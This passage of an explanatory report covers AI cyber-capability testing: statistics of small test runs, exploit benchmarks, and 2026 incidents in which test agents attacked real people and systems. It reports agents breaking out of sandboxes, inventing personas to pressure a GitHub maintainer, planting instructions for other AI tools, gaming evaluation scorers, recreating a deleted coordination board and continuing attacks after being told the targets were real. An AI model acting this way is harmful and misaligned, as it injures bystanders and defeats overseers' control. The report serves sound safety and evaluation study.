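Other differences from a real company could make the test either easier or harder. Zero Energy is small, uses no cloud services, and has no real users who might fall for a trick. It also has none of the forgotten old servers that accumulate on real networks. Haigh noted that it may be more secure than many real company networks. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

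AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a customer could do with the public versions. AISI regards the results as a minimum because better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could improve them.

### What a handful of runs can establish

Chance can greatly affect the result of a test with only ten or twelve runs. Mythos Preview finished three of its first ten runs of The Last Ones, but it might have finished one or five if AISI had repeated those ten runs.

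A 95% confidence interval gives the long-run success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For AISI's three successes in ten runs, the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate the interval, gives a range of about 7% to 65%. If the model's long-run rate were 7%, three or more successes would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would happen only about 2.5% of the time.

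The calculation is simplest when every run fails. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

If a test consists of ten runs, a model that succeeds 31% of the time would still fail all ten in about one test in forty. An attacker using that model would need only three or four attempts on average to succeed, so a score of 0 out of 10 is not very reassuring.

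The table gives the intervals for the results so far, along with a complete failure for comparison.

| Result | Example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | hypothetical | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 26% to 88% |
| 11 of 11 | GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 72% to 100% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 74% to 100% |

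The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a great deal. If the versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 runs between them would split at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in three of ten runs. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the earlier version had never solved it. The new successes make a real improvement more likely.

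More runs would help, but ruling out a low success rate takes many of them. Testers would need 72 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down to 5%, and 367 to bring it down to 1%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 72 runs would cost about $12,000, which a large developer can easily afford. Failed runs might cost more, since an agent that doesn't succeed can keep going until its budget runs out.

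These intervals account only for chance variation between runs, and only if the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. They don't account for the differences between a range and a real network. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes make it very likely that it would solve Zero Energy again, but the 74% figure can't be used to estimate its chances against a bank with security analysts on duty overnight.

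### Attacking offline copies of real software

A cyber range only imitates a real network, but testers can copy a program exactly. They install a particular version of a browser or database on an isolated machine, ask the model for a working exploit, then run it and check whether it gains the intended access. Every installation of that version contains the same code, so an exploit that works on the test copy will usually work on others with similar settings.

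Sandboxed tests solve much of the problem of abilities that seem impossible to test without causing harm. Testers can find out, without touching anyone else's computer, whether a model can break into a widely used program. But they can't find out how many people have failed to update the program, how quickly defenders would react, or what a self-spreading tool would do at scale. They also can't copy a service that runs only on another company's servers unless that company helps.

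OpenAI used this method on GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, says the model "saturates" the benchmark, which means the test can no longer distinguish it from a more capable model.

A perfect score on known flaws may also reflect contamination, which means that the model's training data contained the answers or material close to them. Security researchers often publish explanations of serious flaws, and sometimes working exploits. A model trained on those pages may be remembering a solution instead of working one out.

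How much it matters that a model remembers exploits from its training data depends on what the testers want to know. If they worry that an amateur will use the model to attack people who haven't installed their updates, a remembered exploit is as dangerous as an original one. But if they want to know whether the model can break programs whose flaws nobody has published, a score that includes remembered exploits overstates its ability, because memory won't help it there.

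OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a newer test set of 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. All of them were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs embedded in web pages. The company reports that Astra got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing far fewer tokens. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score on this set as 39.0%. Solving a whole number of the 20 flaws would give a multiple of 5%, so the score is presumably an average over several attempts at each flaw. The results reflect the access OpenAI gives approved security defenders, not the default public version.

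The newer flaws might be harder to exploit, which could explain some of the drop from 100% to 39%, though noze comes close to attributing all of it to contamination. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public. If that model also did much worse on the newer set, that would show the newer flaws are harder. If it did equally well on both, memory would be the likelier explanation for Astra's perfect score.

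While working on the newer set, Astra also found two zero-days and used them as part of an exploit. Nobody had published these flaws, so contamination can't explain the result. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers.

In the last group of tests, experts had Astra look for zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in a browser and an operating system that were both hardened with extra protections against attack. Astra found zero-days in both. In the browser, it combined flaws into an exploit that could run commands on the computer itself when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it got from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity based on these results and the benchmarks. The results are strong evidence that Astra can carry out such attacks, but they show little about how reliably it can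 do so, because OpenAI did not state how many targets the experts tried or how closely they guided the model.

### FrontierCyber

The security company Irregular ran a broader test of this kind with OpenAI's cooperation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the test, FrontierCyber, which has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that testers can verify, but no planted flaw or prepared route. Some require the model to discover a new flaw, and others to exploit a known one in a realistic set-up.

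GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges in advance by expected difficulty.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Unless this is chance, Irregular's specialists did not predict very well which of these tasks would be difficult for a model. A developer should therefore be careful about assuming that a model that fails at moderately difficult attacks will also fail at harder ones.

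Astra found several zero-days during the tests. One affected even the latest version of a widely used database and let an attacker with network access to it run commands on its server. Another, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Irregular withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in systems people use.

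Astra used a third zero-day to get its own code running inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. With normal settings, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past that barrier. Testers have to describe their set-up exactly, because readers told only that the model "broke a browser" would overestimate what it did.

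Irregular also tested skills that are hard to measure on a range without defenders. On short tasks about evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was far ahead on most other tests. If that pattern holds in larger attacks, Zero Energy probably overstates how much more dangerous the newer models are to a company that monitors its network. Testing the same range with a security team in place would help show whether it does, since scores on short tasks may not carry over to a two-day intrusion.

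### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

Testers need only one verified success to know that a model can complete an attack under the test conditions. If the model fails, they know only that it didn't succeed on those runs with those tools, instructions and budget. To show that it lacks the ability, they would have to rule out every other combination that a determined user might try.

When Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower range in April 2026, the agent got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test barely measured its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into the result, and about a month later a newer version of the model solved the range. A developer who had taken the April failure as proof that the model lacked this ability would have had to withdraw the claim within weeks.

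Token budgets also make failures hard to interpret. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress as its token use approached the limit of 100 million, and AISI expected it to get further with more. A failure at that limit is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the ability. The Decoder notes that older models such as GPT-4o levelled off early, so their failures are better evidence of inability.

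A model may also fail a task once and solve it on a later attempt. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. A single attempt at each scenario would typically have produced about four failures, three of them on scenarios the model could solve.

Careful tests of the same model can seem to disagree. Irregular found that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas OpenAI's experts reported working exploits against a hardened browser and operating system. The two used different tests and may have meant different things by "hardened". If OpenAI's results are accurate, Astra's failures in Irregular's tests suggest that such attacks are difficult for the model or need expert help, not that the model can't do them.

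Testers can learn more from a failure if they confirm that the task is possible, either by planting a route or by finding another model that succeeds. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy were hard to interpret until the Astra models showed that the network could be breached. Testers can also raise the budget until progress stops, and add hints to see where the difficulty lies. A model that fails even when told which flaw to use probably has trouble with more than finding the flaw. Testers still have to check for refusals and sandbagging.

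A success establishes a capability only under the conditions of the test. GPT-6 Astra can take over a network like Zero Energy from the inside when nobody is watching and some protections are off. Testers would have to add people watching the network to find out whether it could still do so. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, in which the attacker would face a security team or a simulation of one.

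## When a contained test reaches real systems

A sandboxed test is safe for outsiders only while the sandbox holds. Between January and July 2026, AI agents taking cyber tests attacked real people and organisations that were not part of the tests. The tests affected these outsiders as a release would have, much as Morris's experiment did.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complained in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people were lumping different failures together. AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs by accident, and OpenAI's agents had found their own way out. The differences matter because a precaution against one failure may not prevent another. For example, checking the connections before a test can catch an accidental one, but it won't reveal an unknown software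 flaw.

### Internet access left open on purpose

In late July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, one existing and one new, to compare the ranges. It did 122 runs in total. It blocked the agents from its own internal systems but let them use the open internet, so that they could download tools and have the same resources as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

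In ten of the runs, agents took actions outside the test, 19 in all. AISI's figures imply this split:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to selected partners, went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs. The runs affected one another, so this isn't a clean rate. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts for them to reuse. Later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

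That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that the intended target is likely to install. It tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, who approve changes, and invented several people to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people, and hid instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent chose two developers, who had no connection to the test, because of coincidental matches in its searches.

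The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public opened it, but only in an isolated environment because they suspected what it was. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it concedes that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on someone being vigilant.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less dramatic, and sources differ on whether the prompt prohibited them. According to iTnews, the model opened accounts with six outside services and exposed attack equipment to the internet, but a technical mismatch kept the equipment from working. The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей* reports that OpenAI described both actions as going online in ways that the prompt prohibited. But AISI says one cause of the incident was that it had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people.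 These accounts can both be true if the prompt prohibited only some connections.

AISI noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July, and it might have continued longer if the agent had used only ordinary connections.

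According to AISI, the agents did all this to complete the task. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had no solution within the rules, which probably pushed it toward less legitimate solutions. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI had not instructed the agents not to attack outsiders, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Nobody was watching the runs live.

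AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, since on 21 July, four days before the trouble began, it published a post reporting cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Isolation that failed by accident

Anthropic, by contrast, believed its agents were offline. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, all in capture-the-flag evaluations built by one outside partner. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems Claude was allowed to attack.

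The consequences for outsiders were worse in these cases than in AISI's. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties, then stopped after identifying the accounts as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task.

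Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. Anthropic found three of them in July by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic could contact had not detected the intrusion until it told them, according to a commentary in SC Media. The scan missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

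The three incidents from the first scan involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. That average includes many sound scenarios, so the risk in the faulty ones was much higher.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a very similar case at OpenAI. Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, had mistakenly given OpenAI's models internet access, and they broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. According to SC Media, Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed back to a single fault in one evaluation scenario. An outside tester makes an evaluation more independent, but when several developers hire the same one, a single mistake can affect all of them. Meta also disclosed that a testing error had connected one of its models to the internet,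 where it exploited a flaw at another company.

At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Isolation that agents broke

In the largest incident, the test environment had real barriers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could write exploits, with its production classifiers switched off. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the published records, OpenAI had limited the agents' network access to an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6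 Sol.

Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions by the agents, which also touched four accounts at four other services. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to Scientific American, OpenAI researchers said at a conference that the company had deleted the board and rebuilt the system behind it, but the agents re-created the board by another method.

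The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. While OpenAI's problem was missing classifiers, Hugging Face's investigators were hindered by safety filters. When they asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the filters blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

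The agents' motive for targeting Hugging Face is less certain. Siddik summarises early accounts in which they were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the evaluation. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Both are ways of gaming the test, but moving the answers somewhere safer would address only attempts to steal them.

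Based on testing after the incident, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. This may well be right, but OpenAI is assessing its own safeguards. It also gives little reassurance that testing is safe, because the testers had switched those safeguards off.

### Did the models know their targets were real?

AISI could not say for certain when its Mythos 5 agent understood that it was acting in the real world. At one point the agent wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". It then seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were still part of the exercise. That conclusion isn't absurd, since a test could include a real website and people hired to play a role on it, but it also allowed the agent to continue.

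In July, Anthropic wrote that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew this in September, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. A model's statement about its beliefs is a self-report, and it has the same problem as a statement about its untested abilities.

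So Anthropic looked for other evidence. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the PyPI incident one at a time, without the rest of the record. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to take these outputs as signs of a real system. Anthropic also edited the evidence in the record and re-ran the model from various points. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model admitted the possibility of harm more often, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning combined with a reckless pursuit of the task.

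AISI ran a similar experiment on its own incident and published the results on 23 October. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, it sometimes agreed that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead. It also mistook real people for simulated ones but never made the opposite mistake, which an honestly confused agent should sometimes make.

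This behavior looks more persistent than what Anthropic found, since no amount of clarification seems to have stopped the model. But the tests differed, and a sentence in a summary may be easier to explain away than overwhelming evidence from the system itself.

The replayed attacks presumably never reached the maintainer, so the edited summary was false about the replay the model was in. If the model suspected this, its willingness to continue is weaker evidence against it. Anthropic raises the same doubt about its own simulations.

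The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. It proceeded much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission. The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, but this was probably luck, because it carried on in most replays.

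Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of models "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried, because agents from several developers chose routes that their operators had not authorised. The human decisions clearly mattered, but they don't explain the differences between models. When Anthropic re-ran the GitHub incident with four models from the same point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for the other three (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

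### The cost of a realistic test

Switching off the cyber classifiers shows what a model could do for someone who got past them. Internet access makes the test more realistic, because real attackers look things up, download tools and deceive people.

Each of these changes also removes a protection for outsiders. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Measuring a dangerous ability as accurately as possible therefore requires testing it under the conditions where it can do the most harm.

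Repeated runs make this worse. Testers need many runs to pin down a success rate, and every run is another chance for something to go wrong. If an agent leaves the scope of a test in a fraction *q* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With Mythos 5's 21%, even ten runs, as few as AISI gave Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, give about a 90% chance.

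A tester can ease this trade-off by switching off the classifiers but keeping the agent offline. AISI granted internet access mainly so that agents could download tools, and it could have supplied copies inside the range. Testing offline loses little unless the question is whether the model can manipulate strangers or attack live services, which a sealed range can't test.

A sealed range isn't completely safe either, as OpenAI discovered. A model good enough at hacking to be worth testing may be good enough to break the container. Telling a model that it is offline when it isn't can also backfire. Anthropic's prompts gave Claude an excuse to dismiss every sign of the real internet as part of the simulation.

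### Changes to testing

Martin concluded that the common failure in the incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents. Hobbhahn called AISI's experiment good science and reasonable practice, but agreed that it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

After its incident, AISI committed to monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen. It also decided to require testers to justify internet access each time, to give its cyber ranges the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had, and to check that each task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Its later Zero Energy tests blocked internet access, though a router in that range was misconfigured.

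OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and held back a large training run until 28 August.

On 16 October a centre at the US standards agency NIST, another at the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to The Vanguard USA. They concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, explicitly or implicitly. Including implicit limits matters here because Anthropic's prompts had never specified which systems were off limits.

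The agencies advise operators to:

- give an agent only the access its task needs, and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway to a short list of approved addresses
- attack their own controls and monitors before relying on them
- plant canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them
- decide in advance when to shut a test down, and preserve the model and the environment for investigators
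- confirm that the monitors and shutdown switches work before restarting, and report incidents and near misses.

These measures would have helped in some cases more than in others. Trying to reach an outside website from inside the test environment would probably have exposed the accidental connections in a few minutes. A list of approved addresses would have stopped AISI's agents, unless it included GitHub, which people also use to download tools. OpenAI already routed its agents' traffic through a restricted service, but the agents broke that service. Catching and stopping them would then have depended on the canaries, live monitors and shutdown plans.

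Monitors can also fail. When Anthropic tested several on its three main incidents, its new live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that read the models' written reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's mistaken argument that everything was simulated.

As a more mundane precaution, the commentary in SC Media proposes that testers keep a dated record of every run, with its exact configuration and network settings, so that when they find a fault they can tell which runs it affected. Anthropic's first scan overlooked a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access, the sort of gap such records could close.

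### Re-creations that seem to disagree

Developers and testers have also simulated parts of these incidents to see whether newer models would do the same, with mixed results.

OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and surrounded them with decoys, to see whether a model would attack the nearby security infrastructure instead of doing its task. Anthropic built several tests, including one that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. In a simulation with the cyber classifiers off, AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would attack an out-of-bounds software supply chain. It reported that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models, and The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives the percentages.

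| Test | What counted | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's decoys | Trying to reach a decoy | GPT-5.6 Sol: 56% | GPT-6 Astra: none |
| Anthropic's out-of-scope challenge | Taking a severely harmful action | Claude Mythos 5: about 80% | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| AISI's supply-chain simulation | Completing an attack that nobody requested | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |

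On OpenAI's test, Astra looks far safer than Sol. On AISI's it looks more than four times as likely to cause harm.

Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI counted attempts while AISI's percentages are for completed attacks. An agent completes an attack only if it tries and succeeds:

P(completes) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, having tried)

Suppose both models tried to attack in 40% of AISI's runs. Sol's 6.3% would then mean that about 16% of its attempts succeeded, and Astra's 29.2% would mean that about 73% did. Astra is much better at hacking, so it could score worse on this test without being any more willing to attack. Capability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. AISI describes Astra as performing unsanctioned supply-chain activity more frequently, which suggests it may also have tried more often.

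Astra may also have learned a narrow lesson. OpenAI trained the model to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope, and designed the decoy test with the Hugging Face incident in mind. A model trained to leave surrounding infrastructure alone won't necessarily treat a stranger's software project as off limits too, especially if nobody has told it to. A few days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the decoy test related to the model's training. The revised card adds that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Even in the test setting, a score of zero can't rule out a low rate of attempts.

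Evaluation awareness could distort the two results in opposite directions. A model that spots a decoy has a reason to leave it alone, while a model that decides a software project is simulated may see no harm in attacking it. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, but Mythos 5 had wrongly stated the same thing on the real internet.

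The most useful next step would be to give Sol and Astra both OpenAI's test and AISI's, and to count attempted and completed attacks separately. If Astra tried to attack the supply chain no more often than Sol did, its higher score would mostly reflect skill. If it tried more often but stopped when the prompt explicitly put outside projects off limits, testers would know that they need to state that boundary. If it tried more often and ignored the boundary, they would have to rely on the container and the monitors.

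## The ethics of testing harmful tools on live systems and people

Nobody decided that AI agents should attack strangers in the incidents of 2026, but a tester could choose to run a live test, one that acts on real systems or people outside a sandbox. The temptation is understandable because a sandbox can't fully reproduce how a program spreads across unknown machines, how alert defenders respond, or what people do when they don't know they are part of a test.

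### What only the real world can show

The spread of a worm is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled Code Red, a worm that spread between web servers in July 2001. Their equation follows *a*, the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected so far:

da/dt = K·a(1 − a)

*K* is the number of machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start, when nearly all the vulnerable machines are clean. As the infected share, *a*, rises, more machines are attacking, so the worm spreads faster. But more of the attacks hit machines that already have the worm, so the factor (1 − *a*) gradually slows the growth. For a given *K*, the infected share grows at the same speed on a large network as on a small one.

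Solving the equation gives the time the worm needs to grow from a share a₀ to a share *a*:

t = (1/K) × ln[a(1 − a₀) / (a₀(1 − a))]

Suppose defenders notice a worm when it has infected 0.1% of the vulnerable machines, and then need four hours to block it.

| K (per hour) | Time from 0.1% to 50% infected | Share infected after four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9.9 hours | 2% |
| 1.2 | 5.8 hours | 11% |
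| 1.8 | 3.8 hours | 57% |

A tester who estimates *K* at 1.2 will conclude that the defenders can block the worm well before it reaches half the machines. If *K* is really 1.8, the defenders will finish about ten minutes too late.

The highest and lowest values in the table come from real outbreaks. Staniford and colleagues found that a *K* of about 1.8 fitted the outbreak of 19 July, and about 0.7 fitted the outbreak of 1 August, when the same program became active again. They inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in between. So nobody could have worked out *K* from the program alone. Sandbox tests can show how often a copy of a worm tries to spread, but how often it succeeds depends on what other people have done to their machines at the time.

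A tester could survey how many machines still have the flaw and run the model with a range of values for *K*. This is worth doing, but the results may vary too widely to be conclusive, since those in the table range from a nuisance to a disaster. The model also assumes that nobody repairs a machine during the outbreak and that every infected machine attacks at the same rate. In practice, people patch and disconnect machines, and the worm's own traffic can slow its spread.

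Researchers can study worms that other people release. Staniford, in a message that Williams (2001) passed on in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics*, wrote that he had estimated the spread rate on 1 August before the outbreak showed any sign of levelling off. Watching an outbreak harms nobody, but researchers can't learn anything from it about a tool that is still in the laboratory.

Defenders are harder to model than machines. Testers can put a security team in a cyber range, but the team will know that an attack is coming and will have little else to do. On a real network, the attack may arrive while the one person on duty is dealing with a failed backup.

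The same difficulty arises with anyone an attacker might deceive. If testers tell a programmer that they are checking whether she would approve a malicious change, she will probably read more carefully, just as an AI system may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

### Why run a live test, and why not

The argument for live testing is that false reassurance also harms people. If a developer releases a model because its attacks failed in an unrealistic sandbox, the first live test will be a real attack by a criminal, who won't report the results. Defenders may also need evidence from their own systems before they will spend money on fixing a weakness. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, give an example in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020). In 2013 Lu and other researchers showed that malicious software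 could get through Apple's review of apps, and Wu and Lu say this led Apple to strengthen its system soon afterwards. The example is fair, although Wu and Lu aren't neutral, because they were defending a controversial experiment of their own.

This argument works only if the result could change somebody's decision. Suppose a developer has already decided to keep a worm-writing model from the public. Releasing one of its worms to learn whether it infects 10,000 machines or 100,000 would then harm people for nothing.

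The main argument against live testing is that the people who bear the risk haven't agreed to it, and many of them are bystanders with nothing to gain. The tester may also be unable to stop the test. The Code Red worm was written to stop spreading on a set date, but some infected computers had their clocks set wrong. Those machines kept the worm going until 1 August, when its code allowed it to spread everywhere again. A tester who relied on a similar timer might never discover this problem in a laboratory where all the clocks are right.

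Good intentions are also a poor legal defence. US courts convicted Morris without requiring proof that he had meant to cause damage.

### The Menlo Report

Researchers have a set of principles for weighing these arguments. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, adapted the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethics for medical and behavioural research, to work on computers and networks. They kept its three principles and added a fourth:

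- Respect for persons means that people take part voluntarily, after learning what the research involves, and that researchers also consider people who are affected without being its target.
- Beneficence means weighing the likely harms against the likely benefits, reducing the harms, and planning what to do if something goes wrong.
- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly, and not choosing subjects because they are convenient.
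- Respect for law and public interest means checking which laws apply, being open about methods and results, and taking responsibility for them.

US research rules traditionally ask whether a study involves "human subjects". Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues propose asking whether a study could harm humans, because a computer experiment can hurt people whom the researchers never meet or study.

Under the US rules that the report follows, an ethics board can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver won't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the research wouldn't be practicable without the waiver, and the researchers tell the subjects afterwards whenever appropriate. A study has to meet all of these conditions, so a researcher can't justify a dangerous experiment by pointing out that nobody would have agreed to it.

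The principles do not require zero risk either. For example, a researcher who runs malicious software behind several layers of protection might still infect somebody else's computer by accident. *The Menlo Report* advises boards to compare that risk with the risks computer users already face every day, and to weigh it against the value of understanding the software. This is a good defence of most sandboxed tests, but it is weaker for a tool more capable than anything in circulation, because an escape would expose people to a risk they don't already face.

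### Releasing a worm

A deliberately released worm does badly on all four principles. Its author can't ask the owners of the affected machines for consent, because nobody knows in advance who they will be, and the risk is too high to waive consent. The author also can't plan properly for accidents, because the worm will reach people who aren't on any contact list. The burden falls largely on people who have been slow to patch their machines. Breaking into those machines is also generally illegal.

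The Welchia worm of 2003 was apparently an attempt to do more good than harm by repairing the machines it entered. According to a chronology from NANOG, a group for network operators, Microsoft announced a serious flaw in Windows on 16 July, the Blaster worm appeared on 11 August, and Welchia followed on 18 August. Welchia got in through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster if it found it, and tried to install Microsoft's patch.

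Welchia then brought web services on 50,000 US Navy computers almost to a standstill, as Route Fifty reported in *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The worm had no Blaster infection to remove from this network, because the Navy had updated its antivirus software in time. The Navy also already had the Microsoft patch that Welchia tried to install. It was testing the patch first, because earlier patches had caused problems, and planned to roll it out that same week.

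Welchia's author couldn't have known any of this without asking. From outside, an owner who is testing a patch looks the same as one who has forgotten about it. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network, later said he wished the Navy had installed the patch two days earlier. But he was judging his own decision in hindsight, which is different from a stranger making it for him.

Installing the patch didn't guarantee safety either, because Welchia also spread through a second flaw, as Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec warned in InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*. The worm was still active in late September, when it disrupted the US State Department's computer system for screening visa applicants. The outage lasted a few hours and was "not a major problem", according to an Associated Press report cited by Naraine (2003) in *Welchia Hits State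 Department Computers*.

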